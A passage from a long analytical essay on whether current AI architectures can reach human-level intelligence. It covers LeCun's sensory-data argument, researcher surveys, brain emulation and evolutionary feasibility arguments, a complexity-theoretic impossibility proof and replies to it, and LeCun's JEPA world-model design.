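In the newer calculation, LeCun rounds both the child's visual data and the text to 100 TB. Between the two versions, his figure for the optic nerve fell tenfold and his figure for text rose, so the ratio of the child's data to the text fell from 58 to less than two. He now argues that four years of sight carry as much data as nearly all the public text on the internet, and that sight teaches things about the physical world that nobody writes down, so his argument no longer depends on text being too small. He concludes that training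 on text alone will never produce human-level AI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in Paris in July 2026, after leaving Meta to build a different kind of system.

One problem with the comparison is that it counts raw bytes rather than information. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, yet the child learns almost nothing. François Chollet, an AI researcher who also criticizes reliance on scale, has estimated that less than 1 megabyte of information enters the visual system each second. Text can be compressed too, but it consists of things people thought worth writing down.

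People who are blind from birth are a more direct counterexample. They receive none of the 115 TB and are as intelligent as anyone else, which shows that intelligence doesn't depend on a huge volume of visual data. Their case doesn't show that text is enough, because they still learn about objects and space through touch, movement and hearing.

Even if LeCun is right about text, his conclusion applies only to systems trained on text alone, and many leading models also take in images. A shortage of sensory experience would be a reason to change the training data rather than the architecture. LeCun's case for a new design depends on his further claim that predicting the next token is the wrong way to learn from the world, and the byte count is not evidence for that claim.

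Current designs compare less favorably with children when only words are counted. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child could hear about 105 million words by the age of four, at 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. LeCun treats a token as roughly a word, so a model trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens uses about 190,000 to 290,000 times as many words as the child. A blind child learns to speak from the same hundred million words, so visual data cannot fully explain why children need so many fewer.

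This is close to Chollet's own objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. On this view, a high score on a familiar kind of task may reflect only extensive practice. He designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. Large language models did badly on them for years. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. An earlier OpenAI model had scored 5% that year. ARC Prize has since issued harder versions. The o3 results on the first version suggest that the obstacle was partly a lack of computing power, since the same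 model did better with more.

Chollet's definition also differs from the behavioural one used here. A system that needs a hundred thousand times more practice than a person can still match a person's performance, and developers can copy it once it is trained. Evolution also gives a newborn a head start that a network with random weights lacks. The inefficiency matters most where experience is scarce. A computer can check millions of attempts in mathematics, but a system can't get millions of graded attempts at running a hospital. Text is also running short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text some time between 2026 and 2032, and they treat whether AI-written text can fully replace it as an open question.

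### Learning on the job and other missing parts

Developers train a model's weights and then hold them fixed while people use it. A new employee gets better at the job for months, but the model starts each task with the same abilities, apart from what it can read in the text in front of it or in notes from earlier work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, assembled 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the study found that current systems cannot learn continuously, lack the structured memory of particular events that people have, struggle with long-term planning, and have gaps in causal reasoning.

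It's hard to tell how many of these are missing parts. Long-term planning looks more like an ability that current designs have to a limited and growing degree. Sarma and colleagues report a measure by the research group METR in which the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, measured in human working time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That steady growth would be surprising if planning needed a component that these systems lacked entirely.

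Continual learning is a better candidate for something current designs lack. Developers can give a model a searchable store of notes or periodically retrain it on records of its work, and both methods count as current designs. Whether notes can substitute for changing the weights probably depends on the job. Notes work well for facts, such as who approves an invoice, but they may work badly for skills, just as reading about the violin doesn't teach anyone to play it. Frequent retraining might solve that problem if it can be made cheap and doesn't damage other abilities. Sceptics have identified a real gap between people and current systems, but they haven't yet shown that closing it takes a new idea.

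Some researchers think the missing component is a body. The society's report, AAAI (2025), has a chapter on "embodied AI", the approach that treats interaction with a real environment as essential to intelligence. The chapter argues that text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share, and that an agent that only watches video cannot learn how to act. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about cause and effect by changing something and seeing what happens. But the chapter adds that embodiment is not strictly necessary for learning causes this way. A model that runs programs and reads the error messages also intervenes and observes the result, though in a much narrower world.

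Robots are the natural test of this view. According to the chapter, nobody could yet build a physical agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacle to doing so. Human-level AI as defined here covers only intellectual tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. Weak robotics counts against current designs only to the extent that it reflects a poor understanding of the physical world, which would also affect intellectual tasks such as engineering or planning surgery. Some of the weakness may have other causes, such as inadequate motors and a shortage of data on movement.

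### What AI researchers think

AAAI also surveyed its wider community. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, a result that sceptics now often cite.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The developers of the largest models work in companies, so the sample underrepresents the people with the most direct experience of scaling, and may also underrepresent people with a commercial interest in scaling's success. Respondents chose which topics to answer, with about 55% taking the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may not represent all 475. If only 150 people had answered, chance could shift the result by about seven points either way, which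 would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern because nobody knows how those who skipped the topic would have answered.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Scaling up" suggests making systems larger, while sufficiency, as defined earlier, also allows refinements. A respondent who expects AGI from transformers with better memory and training could reasonably answer "unlikely". The question also did not cover whether AGI would arrive by some other route, when it might arrive, or which of the four kinds of shortfall the respondent had in mind, so it gives no estimate of the fallback, the probability of human-level AI if current designs fail.

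Answers to a second question do not show that respondents thought a new design was needed, though they are sometimes read that way. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of those asked did not think neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. In AAAI's figures, 61.8% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, an approach that dominated early AI. It is not clear how anyone would measure the share of techniques that are symbolic. Hybrids of symbolic methods and neural networks also already exist, so a respondent could reject neural networks alone and still believe that known methods are enough.

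The 76% is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that current designs will fall short. If, for illustration, those respondents each gave current designs a 20% chance of sufficing and everyone else gave them 60%, the average would be about 30%. With the other inputs from the earlier example, the eventual probability of human-level AI would then be 84%, down from 86%, and the probability by 2035 would be 31%, down from 37%. The opinions are also nearly two years old. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and published in March 2025.

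### Evidence from recent systems

Some of the clearest evidence since then comes from mathematics. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which would have earned a human contestant a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

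This is evidence against some versions of the learning claim. The problems were new, so the models could not simply recall the solutions from their training text, and each problem required an argument of many steps. Any limits on how far transformers can extend a chain of reasoning did not prevent this result. It also suggests that a system can do very well in an abstract field, at least in mathematics, without a child's experience of the physical world.

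Success in a mathematics contest does little to weaken the claim that current designs are missing components. In mathematics, unlike most other work, a program can check whether a proof is correct, and so can give a learner as much feedback as it needs. A contest also supplies the problems and allows only four and a half hours for each set of three. A human-level machine would need to choose its own problems, and to do so in fields where no one can check the answer the same day.

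The updating rule from the previous section shows roughly how much such evidence could matter. Suppose a gold-medal score by 2025 was twice as likely if current designs suffice as if they don't. Someone who had put the probability that current designs suffice at 40% would raise it to 57%. If nothing else changed, their probability of human-level AI by 2035 would rise from 37% to 46%, and their probability of it ever arriving from 86% to 89%. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case would use a ratio much closer to one, and their estimates would hardly change.

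Scores on tests of expert knowledge have also risen. Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, rose from roughly 8% at first to 37% by early 2026.

Models with high scores can still fail in puzzling ways. Sarma and colleagues also point to research from 2024 in which models failed on problems unlike those in their training and reasoned inconsistently over several steps. Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are and whether they reflect fundamental limits or faults that further scaling will remove.

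Inconsistency over many steps can result from small error rates when nothing catches the mistakes, so it does not by itself suggest that current designs lack a necessary component. A model that has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independently, will complete a twenty-step problem without a mistake only about 54% of the time. People make slips too, though they often notice and correct them. A stronger sign that current designs fall short would be a class of simple problems on which successive models stopped improving.

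### What would settle the dispute

Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement over scaling into two questions. The first is whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, as they have across several orders of magnitude. The second is whether the resulting abilities will ever amount to general intelligence. Believers answer yes to both. They see no principled reason for the trend to break at any particular size, and they take the wide range of tasks current models can do as a sign that the models are learning something general. Sceptics say that scaling alone will reach a limit, or that a model can produce fluent language and score well on tests without understanding.

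The two camps can agree about almost every benchmark result, because both expect scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues therefore look at how models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more perform on problems unlike those in their training. These include reasoning about unfamiliar situations, inferring causes, and solving long problems with many steps. The case for current designs becomes much stronger if models at that scale handle such problems robustly, and the case for a new architecture becomes much stronger if performance levels off or stays brittle despite the extra computing power.

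By this standard the Olympiad result is some evidence for current designs, since the problems were new and needed long arguments, but they all came from one field and followed the style of earlier contests. The Olympiad did not test causal inference in messy practical settings, where believers and sceptics would be more likely to predict different results.

The proposed test has two problems. First, nobody can reliably tell whether a model has generalised or has drawn on something similar in its enormous training set, and Sarma and colleagues call designing such tests an unsolved problem. Second, the scoring method can create a false impression of a sudden jump or a hard limit. Sarma and colleagues cite work in which abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly turned out to improve smoothly once researchers gave credit for partial progress. Without partial credit, a model that gets nine of a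 problem's ten steps right scores zero, even though it may be close to solving it.

A plateau could also have several causes. If a $10 billion model stopped improving at unfamiliar problems, training might be failing to find weights that would solve them, the developers might have run out of useful data, or the system might lack a part it needs. Only some of these would call for a new design. Trying the cheaper remedies first, such as new kinds of data or a different notation for reasoning, would help distinguish these causes. Continual learning needs its own test, which could be as simple as putting a model in an unfamiliar job for several months and seeing whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

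## What the brain and its evolution show about feasibility

If current designs fall short, the probability of human-level AI depends on the fallback, the chance that people build it some other way. The best reason not to set the fallback near zero is that human-level intelligence already exists. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses roughly 20 watts, and learns a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Sceptics cite that last difference as evidence against current designs, but it is also evidence that a better design is possible.

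The existence of a thing doesn't show that people can make it, though. There are two well-known arguments that people could make human-level AI, one by copying the brain and the other by doing what evolution did. If a recent theorem about machine learning proved what its discoverers say, these arguments would not be enough to show this.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers sets out the case for copying the brain in four lines:

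1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean AI of at least human level and "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks this is possible because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all the small parts would simulate the whole. The third line, that emulating the brain would produce AI, follows almost by definition, since he judges intelligence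 by behaviour.

An approximate emulation only has to behave as the original brain might have behaved, so the fact that brains are too complex to model perfectly is not an objection. Because tiny errors would grow, nobody could predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday by simulating their brain, but an emulation doesn't need to match its original that closely.

The argument also requires no theory of intelligence. Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system with greater than human intelligence would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied in 2012 that people could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the emulation. Emulation matters so much to the fallback because people could copy a brain without the idea that a new design needs and nobody has yet had, provided they knew which details of the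 brain's cells to copy.

### Objections from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the mind is more than a machine, using a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "these rules do not prove this sentence". The rules cannot prove it, so it is true. Lucas pointed out that a person can see that it is true even though a machine working by those rules cannot prove it. Since the same construction works for every machine, he concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) counts it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer, which the essay opposes.

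The argument fails because a person can see that Gödel's sentence is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and they can't know that about the rules that matter here. Mathematicians can know that simple systems are consistent, but a set of rules that captured everything a mathematician can do would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking whether it contained a contradiction. The person can still say that if the rules are consistent, the sentence is true, but a machine following those rules can prove that too. People also contradict themselves fairly often, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems.

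The physicist Roger Penrose developed a related argument but still treated the brain as physical. He holds that it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. A computer can calculate the predictions of standard quantum mechanics, however slowly, so his view requires physics that nobody has yet discovered. If he is right, the brain is still a machine in Chalmers's sense, but the reason to think people could emulate it fails, because computers could not simulate some microphysical processes.

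Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If brains use nonalgorithmic quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. He gives a similar answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that people, unlike AI, belong to a class of systems more powerful than any Turing machine. Chalmers writes that if people are natural systems with such powers, then nature contains noncomputational processes, and there is no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use them.

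This reply preserves the conclusion, but it means accepting that current designs are insufficient if Penrose is right. No program on an ordinary computer would reach human level, whether it was a transformer or a brain emulation. Human-level AI would require hardware that exploits undiscovered physics, which might exist in some later century but almost certainly not by 2035. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who gave human-level AI an 86% chance of arriving eventually and a 37% chance of arriving by 2035, had ignored Penrose and now gives him a 5% chance of being right. If they think human-level AI would in that case have a 50% chance of arriving eventually and no chance of arriving by 2035, their probabilities fall to about 84% and 35%. To lower either one much further, they would have to find Penrose far more convincing than most physicists and computer scientists do.

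### Rules, nonphysical causes and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 objection to AI applies to hand-written programs, not to current designs. AI researchers at the time wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that human thinking does not work like that. As Chalmers points out, the brain could still be a mechanical system that relies on processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a neural network. A computer running a neural network follows the rules of arithmetic, but nobody has given it rules for recognising a face. Gary Marcus makes nearly the opposite complaint, that neural networks lack explicit machinery for symbols, so the two arguments may be incompatible.

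The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty about computing time. When something happens, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs the event affects. This task is known as the frame problem, and in general it takes an unmanageable amount of computation. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates several sceptical arguments in the language of computer science and classes Fodor's as a conjecture that human-level language may be intractable. This is uncertain partly because people don't always solve the frame problem exactly. They often overlook consequences, and a machine that overlooked about as many would still be at human level.

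Dualists could reject the claim that the brain is a machine. Many forms of dualism would not help them, because if a nonphysical consciousness had no effect on behaviour, physical causes would still explain the behaviour, and an emulation could copy those causes. The objection needs nonphysical processes that change what people do and that nobody can emulate or create artificially. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, finds little evidence for this strong form. He also sees little reason to think that any role consciousness plays in causing behaviour would be impossible to emulate. But he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, and he accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if the strong form is true. Unlike Penrose's physics, such processes might leave engineers with nothing to build, so this possibility lowers the eventual probability of human-level AI by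 nearly the full probability that the strong form is true.

The remaining objections, from John Searle and Ned Block, concern understanding, and Chalmers sets them aside by judging intelligence by behaviour. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Block's machine is quite unlike a brain emulation, which would copy the brain's internal processing as well as its outputs. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates the brain's internal structure would also duplicate its understanding and consciousness.

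### How long copying might take

Most of these objections concern whether anyone could ever emulate a brain. Arkady Plotnitsky asked instead whether the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied with a timetable of what he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thinks that by 2100 people will more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and one more for the body and its surroundings. That final stage partly answers critics who say that intelligence depends on having a body and a culture, since an emulation could include a simulated body in a simulated society, though this would take more resources.

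Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that brain emulation might take only decades, which Chalmers doubted. On Chalmers's timetable, the emulation argument supports a high probability that human-level AI will eventually arrive, but has almost no bearing on whether that happens by 2035.

### The evolutionary argument

The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which makes clear what a critic would have to deny. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared building intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

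Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution for the feasibility of human-level AI. The first is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat the process by running artificial evolution on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did.

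The argument from difficulty is incomplete because intelligence might be hard for engineers even if it was fairly easy for evolution. Engineers have far less time and can run far fewer trials. Closing this gap requires optimism about human ingenuity, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the evidence for such optimism must come from outside the argument. If that evidence were strong enough, the argument from evolution would be unnecessary, since we could expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution.

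### Luck that nobody would notice

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Its evolution on Earth doesn't show this, because any civilisation that wonders about its origins will find that evolution produced it, however rare intelligence is. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems lead by small steps to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, workable brains are so rare and so hard to reach that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. If the second possibility is true, evolution's success on Earth was a fluke and is weak evidence that engineers could do the same.

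How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up, find that your room number is between 1 and 10, and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. Everyone has a number from 1 to 10 after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so finding that you have such a number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it is a hundred times as likely as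 heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number then cancels this exactly, leaving even odds.

Suppose someone initially thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy to evolve, appearing on every planet with life, or hard, appearing on one in a million. Under self-sampling alone, with intelligent beings as the group, the fact that humans evolved doesn't change those odds, because all intelligent beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, easy evolution becomes a million times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce a million times as many civilisations like ours.

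Self-indication therefore saves the evolutionary argument, but perhaps too easily. If hard evolution means that intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use, self-indication would outweigh scientific evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss some complications that limit the effect. The Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce people, and very easy evolution would usually be quicker, which favours an intermediate level of difficulty. The apparent absence of aliens is also some evidence that intelligence is rare, although self-indication favours explanations in which civilisations are common and something stops them from spreading. Even with these complications, extremely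 hard evolution remains unlikely under self-indication.

### Evidence from octopuses and crows

People who reject the self-indication assumption need evidence that their own existence does not guarantee. A civilisation can exist only if every necessary step happened at least once among its ancestors, but no step has to happen twice, so one that did was probably not a fluke.

Shulman and Bostrom found several cases of intelligent behavior evolving separately from the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their food stores. Without training, a crow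 named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, a 20% chance that the great obstacle was getting from the worm to complex learning and tool use, and a 20% chance that the obstacle lay somewhere else. Complex learning evolved repeatedly, in animals such as octopuses and crows, which more or less rules out the second possibility. If this repeated evolution was equally likely under the other two, the chance that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve rises from 60% to 75%. The remaining 25% is the chance that the obstacle lay somewhere else, and these animals provide no evidence about obstacles of that kind.

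Such an obstacle could lie in several places. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, though some biologists think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately. The wormlike ancestor may have had some lucky and inconspicuous feature on which all the later brains depend. Eyes are a precedent, since they evolved in many lineages but always use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. There may also have been a very difficult step between crows and people. No other species took it, but that is only weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach human level may prevent others from following, as humans arguably did when they drove their closest relatives to extinction. An octopus may also learn by a method that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program's method cannot be extended to writing a novel.

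Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without self-indication, the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many of the ways it could have been hard. The evolutionary argument should therefore still raise confidence in human-level AI. Chalmers leans towards self-indication, but after reading their paper he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. That seems right, because brains now exist to be copied however unlikely their evolution was, so the selection effect does not weaken the argument from emulation.

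### What it would cost to rerun evolution

If intelligence was fairly easy to evolve, engineers could try to repeat the process in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. Most of it would probably go to testing each creature, which means simulating its brain as it develops and learns, so they counted neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time.

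The total depends on how much detail is needed to model each neuron. In the table, FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second, and the last column is the product of the inputs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS for one neuron | FLOPS to rerun evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
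| Detailed neuron with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but its own inputs imply a lower end of about 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. The most powerful supercomputer when the paper was written managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers had been improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would have taken about 120 years to reach the row of the table that requires the least computation and nearly 190 to reach the one that requires the most. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸, which is still far below even the lowest estimate.

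Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Most natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and selection often worked against larger brains because they use a lot of energy. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the reduction were 25, a computer with 10¹⁹ FLOPS could handle even the most detailed neuron models, but if it were 5, even the crudest model would need 10²⁹ FLOPS. The estimate is therefore compatible with success in the near future and with no success this century. Forecasters have nevertheless used figures like these as an upper limit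 on the computing power human-level AI could require.

Reproducing evolution could take more computation than the table shows, because the table leaves out bodies and their surroundings. Simulating a physically exact world would take an infeasible amount of computation, though an artificial world designed to test reasoning would probably serve better. Using robots in the real world would avoid that computation but might take millions of years. If intelligence appears on only one living planet in a million, engineers who copy evolution should expect to need about a million runs.

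### A proof that learning cannot work

Both arguments treat the existence of brains as good evidence that people could build an equivalent. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) challenges this. It accepts that thinking may be a form of computation, which would make human-like AI possible in principle, but claims to prove that nobody can feasibly produce human-like thinking by learning from data.

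Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program, below some maximum size, that responds to situations as people do. If *s* is a situation, *B* the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that people might show in *s*, then her program *A* has to satisfy:

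Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the score from picking behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. This margin may shrink as the length *n* of the situations grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, and her probability of success may shrink within the same limit. This standard is extremely low, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that if even meeting it is infeasible, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions have no chance.

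The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The puzzle consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. We are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and otherwise there would be none. That would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such learning method can exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists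 believe but nobody has proved.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only because nobody has tested it rigorously. Their theorem covers every future method of learning from behaviour. If they are right, it would therefore lower the probability of reaching human-level AI with other designs, as well as the probability that current designs suffice. It would not cover brain emulation, which starts from a brain rather than from samples of human behaviour.

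### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the mathematics of the puzzle but denies that it applies to people. The informal version of the problem concerns human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including data built to be impossible to learn. So the theorem shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but human behaviour might still be learnable.

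Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Networks for image recognition succeeded partly because their architecture suited the structure of natural images. Children must have such a bias too, because they learn to behave like people from limited examples, even though the theorem applies to a child's brain faced with arbitrary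 data as much as to a computer.

This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealisations only make the task easier, so the real one must be harder. But allowing arbitrary data makes the task much harder, and they don't show that the easier conditions make up for it. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and some way to rule out every helpful bias. Alternatively, the proof could use a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn from examples. For instance, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without seeing the key. But that is a poor test of intelligence, because another person couldn't predict it either.

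Mathematics is a similar case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses an argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem, which has infinitely many instances, is provably hard to compute. Mathematicians still find proofs because they work on particular theorems and don't need a method that handles all of them.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. His later paper adds an argument from evolution. The Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if no physical process can feasibly do that, either the supposedly hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This doesn't refute the theorem directly, because evolution never learned from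 samples of human behaviour. But anyone who makes the broader claim that no feasible process leads to human-level intelligence must either give up a nearly universal belief about computation or accept that people exist by an extraordinary fluke, the same possibility that Shulman and Bostrom found hard to exclude.

### From possible to buildable

The brain shows that no law of nature rules out human-level intelligence in a small, cheap object, whereas travel faster than light has no example and known physics forbids it. But people can take a very long time to build their own version of something found in nature. They watched birds for thousands of years before they built aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion releases energy, but physicists who started trying to build fusion power stations in the 1950s were still trying seventy years later.

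Doubts about whether human-level AI is possible at all should therefore make up only a small part of anyone's uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that intelligence depends on something no artefact could reproduce, and keeps the earlier fallback of 80% for human-level AI eventually arriving without current designs. They must then think it has about an 84% chance of arriving that way if it is possible, since 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.80. Of the remaining 20 percentage points, 5 cover the possibility that it cannot be done, and 15 cover the possibility that people never find out how, or that a war, a ban or a loss of interest stops them.

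The arguments from the brain help very little with nearer dates. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, distinguish the probability of AI in 2040, 2100 and 3000, and label the last "mostly theoretical interest". The emulation argument is strongest on the longest of these timescales, and rerunning evolution would come sooner only if engineers found savings in computation whose size nobody can estimate. Raising the fallback probability for 2035 above the example's 15% requires evidence about a particular method, including what it would cost and how far people have already got with it.

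## Other routes to a machine with human-level intelligence

If current designs fall short, human-level AI will have to come from methods that exist today only as prototypes, partial brain maps or proposals. Some researchers want to change what networks learn to predict, let them keep learning while people use them, or combine them with explicit rules. Others hope to work out how the brain learns, copy a whole brain, or compute with different hardware, including living cells. Each route makes human-level AI more likely in this case only if it avoids whatever stopped current designs.

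### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

A network that learned from video by predicting every pixel would spend much of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, predicts an abstract summary of the next moment instead. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small version with LeCun that shows how this works. It learns from recordings of simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place:

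1. An encoder network reduces the current video frame to a list of 192 numbers, *z*ₜ.
2. A predictor network takes that list and the action that follows, and estimates the list for the next frame, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁.
3. The encoder reduces the real next frame to its own list, *z*ₜ₊₁.
4. Training adjusts both networks to bring the estimate closer to the real list.

Training minimises this quantity:

Loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ*R*

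If the only goal were to minimize the squared distance between the two lists, the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every frame the same list, a failure researchers call collapse. The penalty *R* prevents this by requiring the lists from many frames to spread out in a bell curve in every direction, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Earlier versions of JEPA needed as many as seven such terms, or an encoder trained beforehand.

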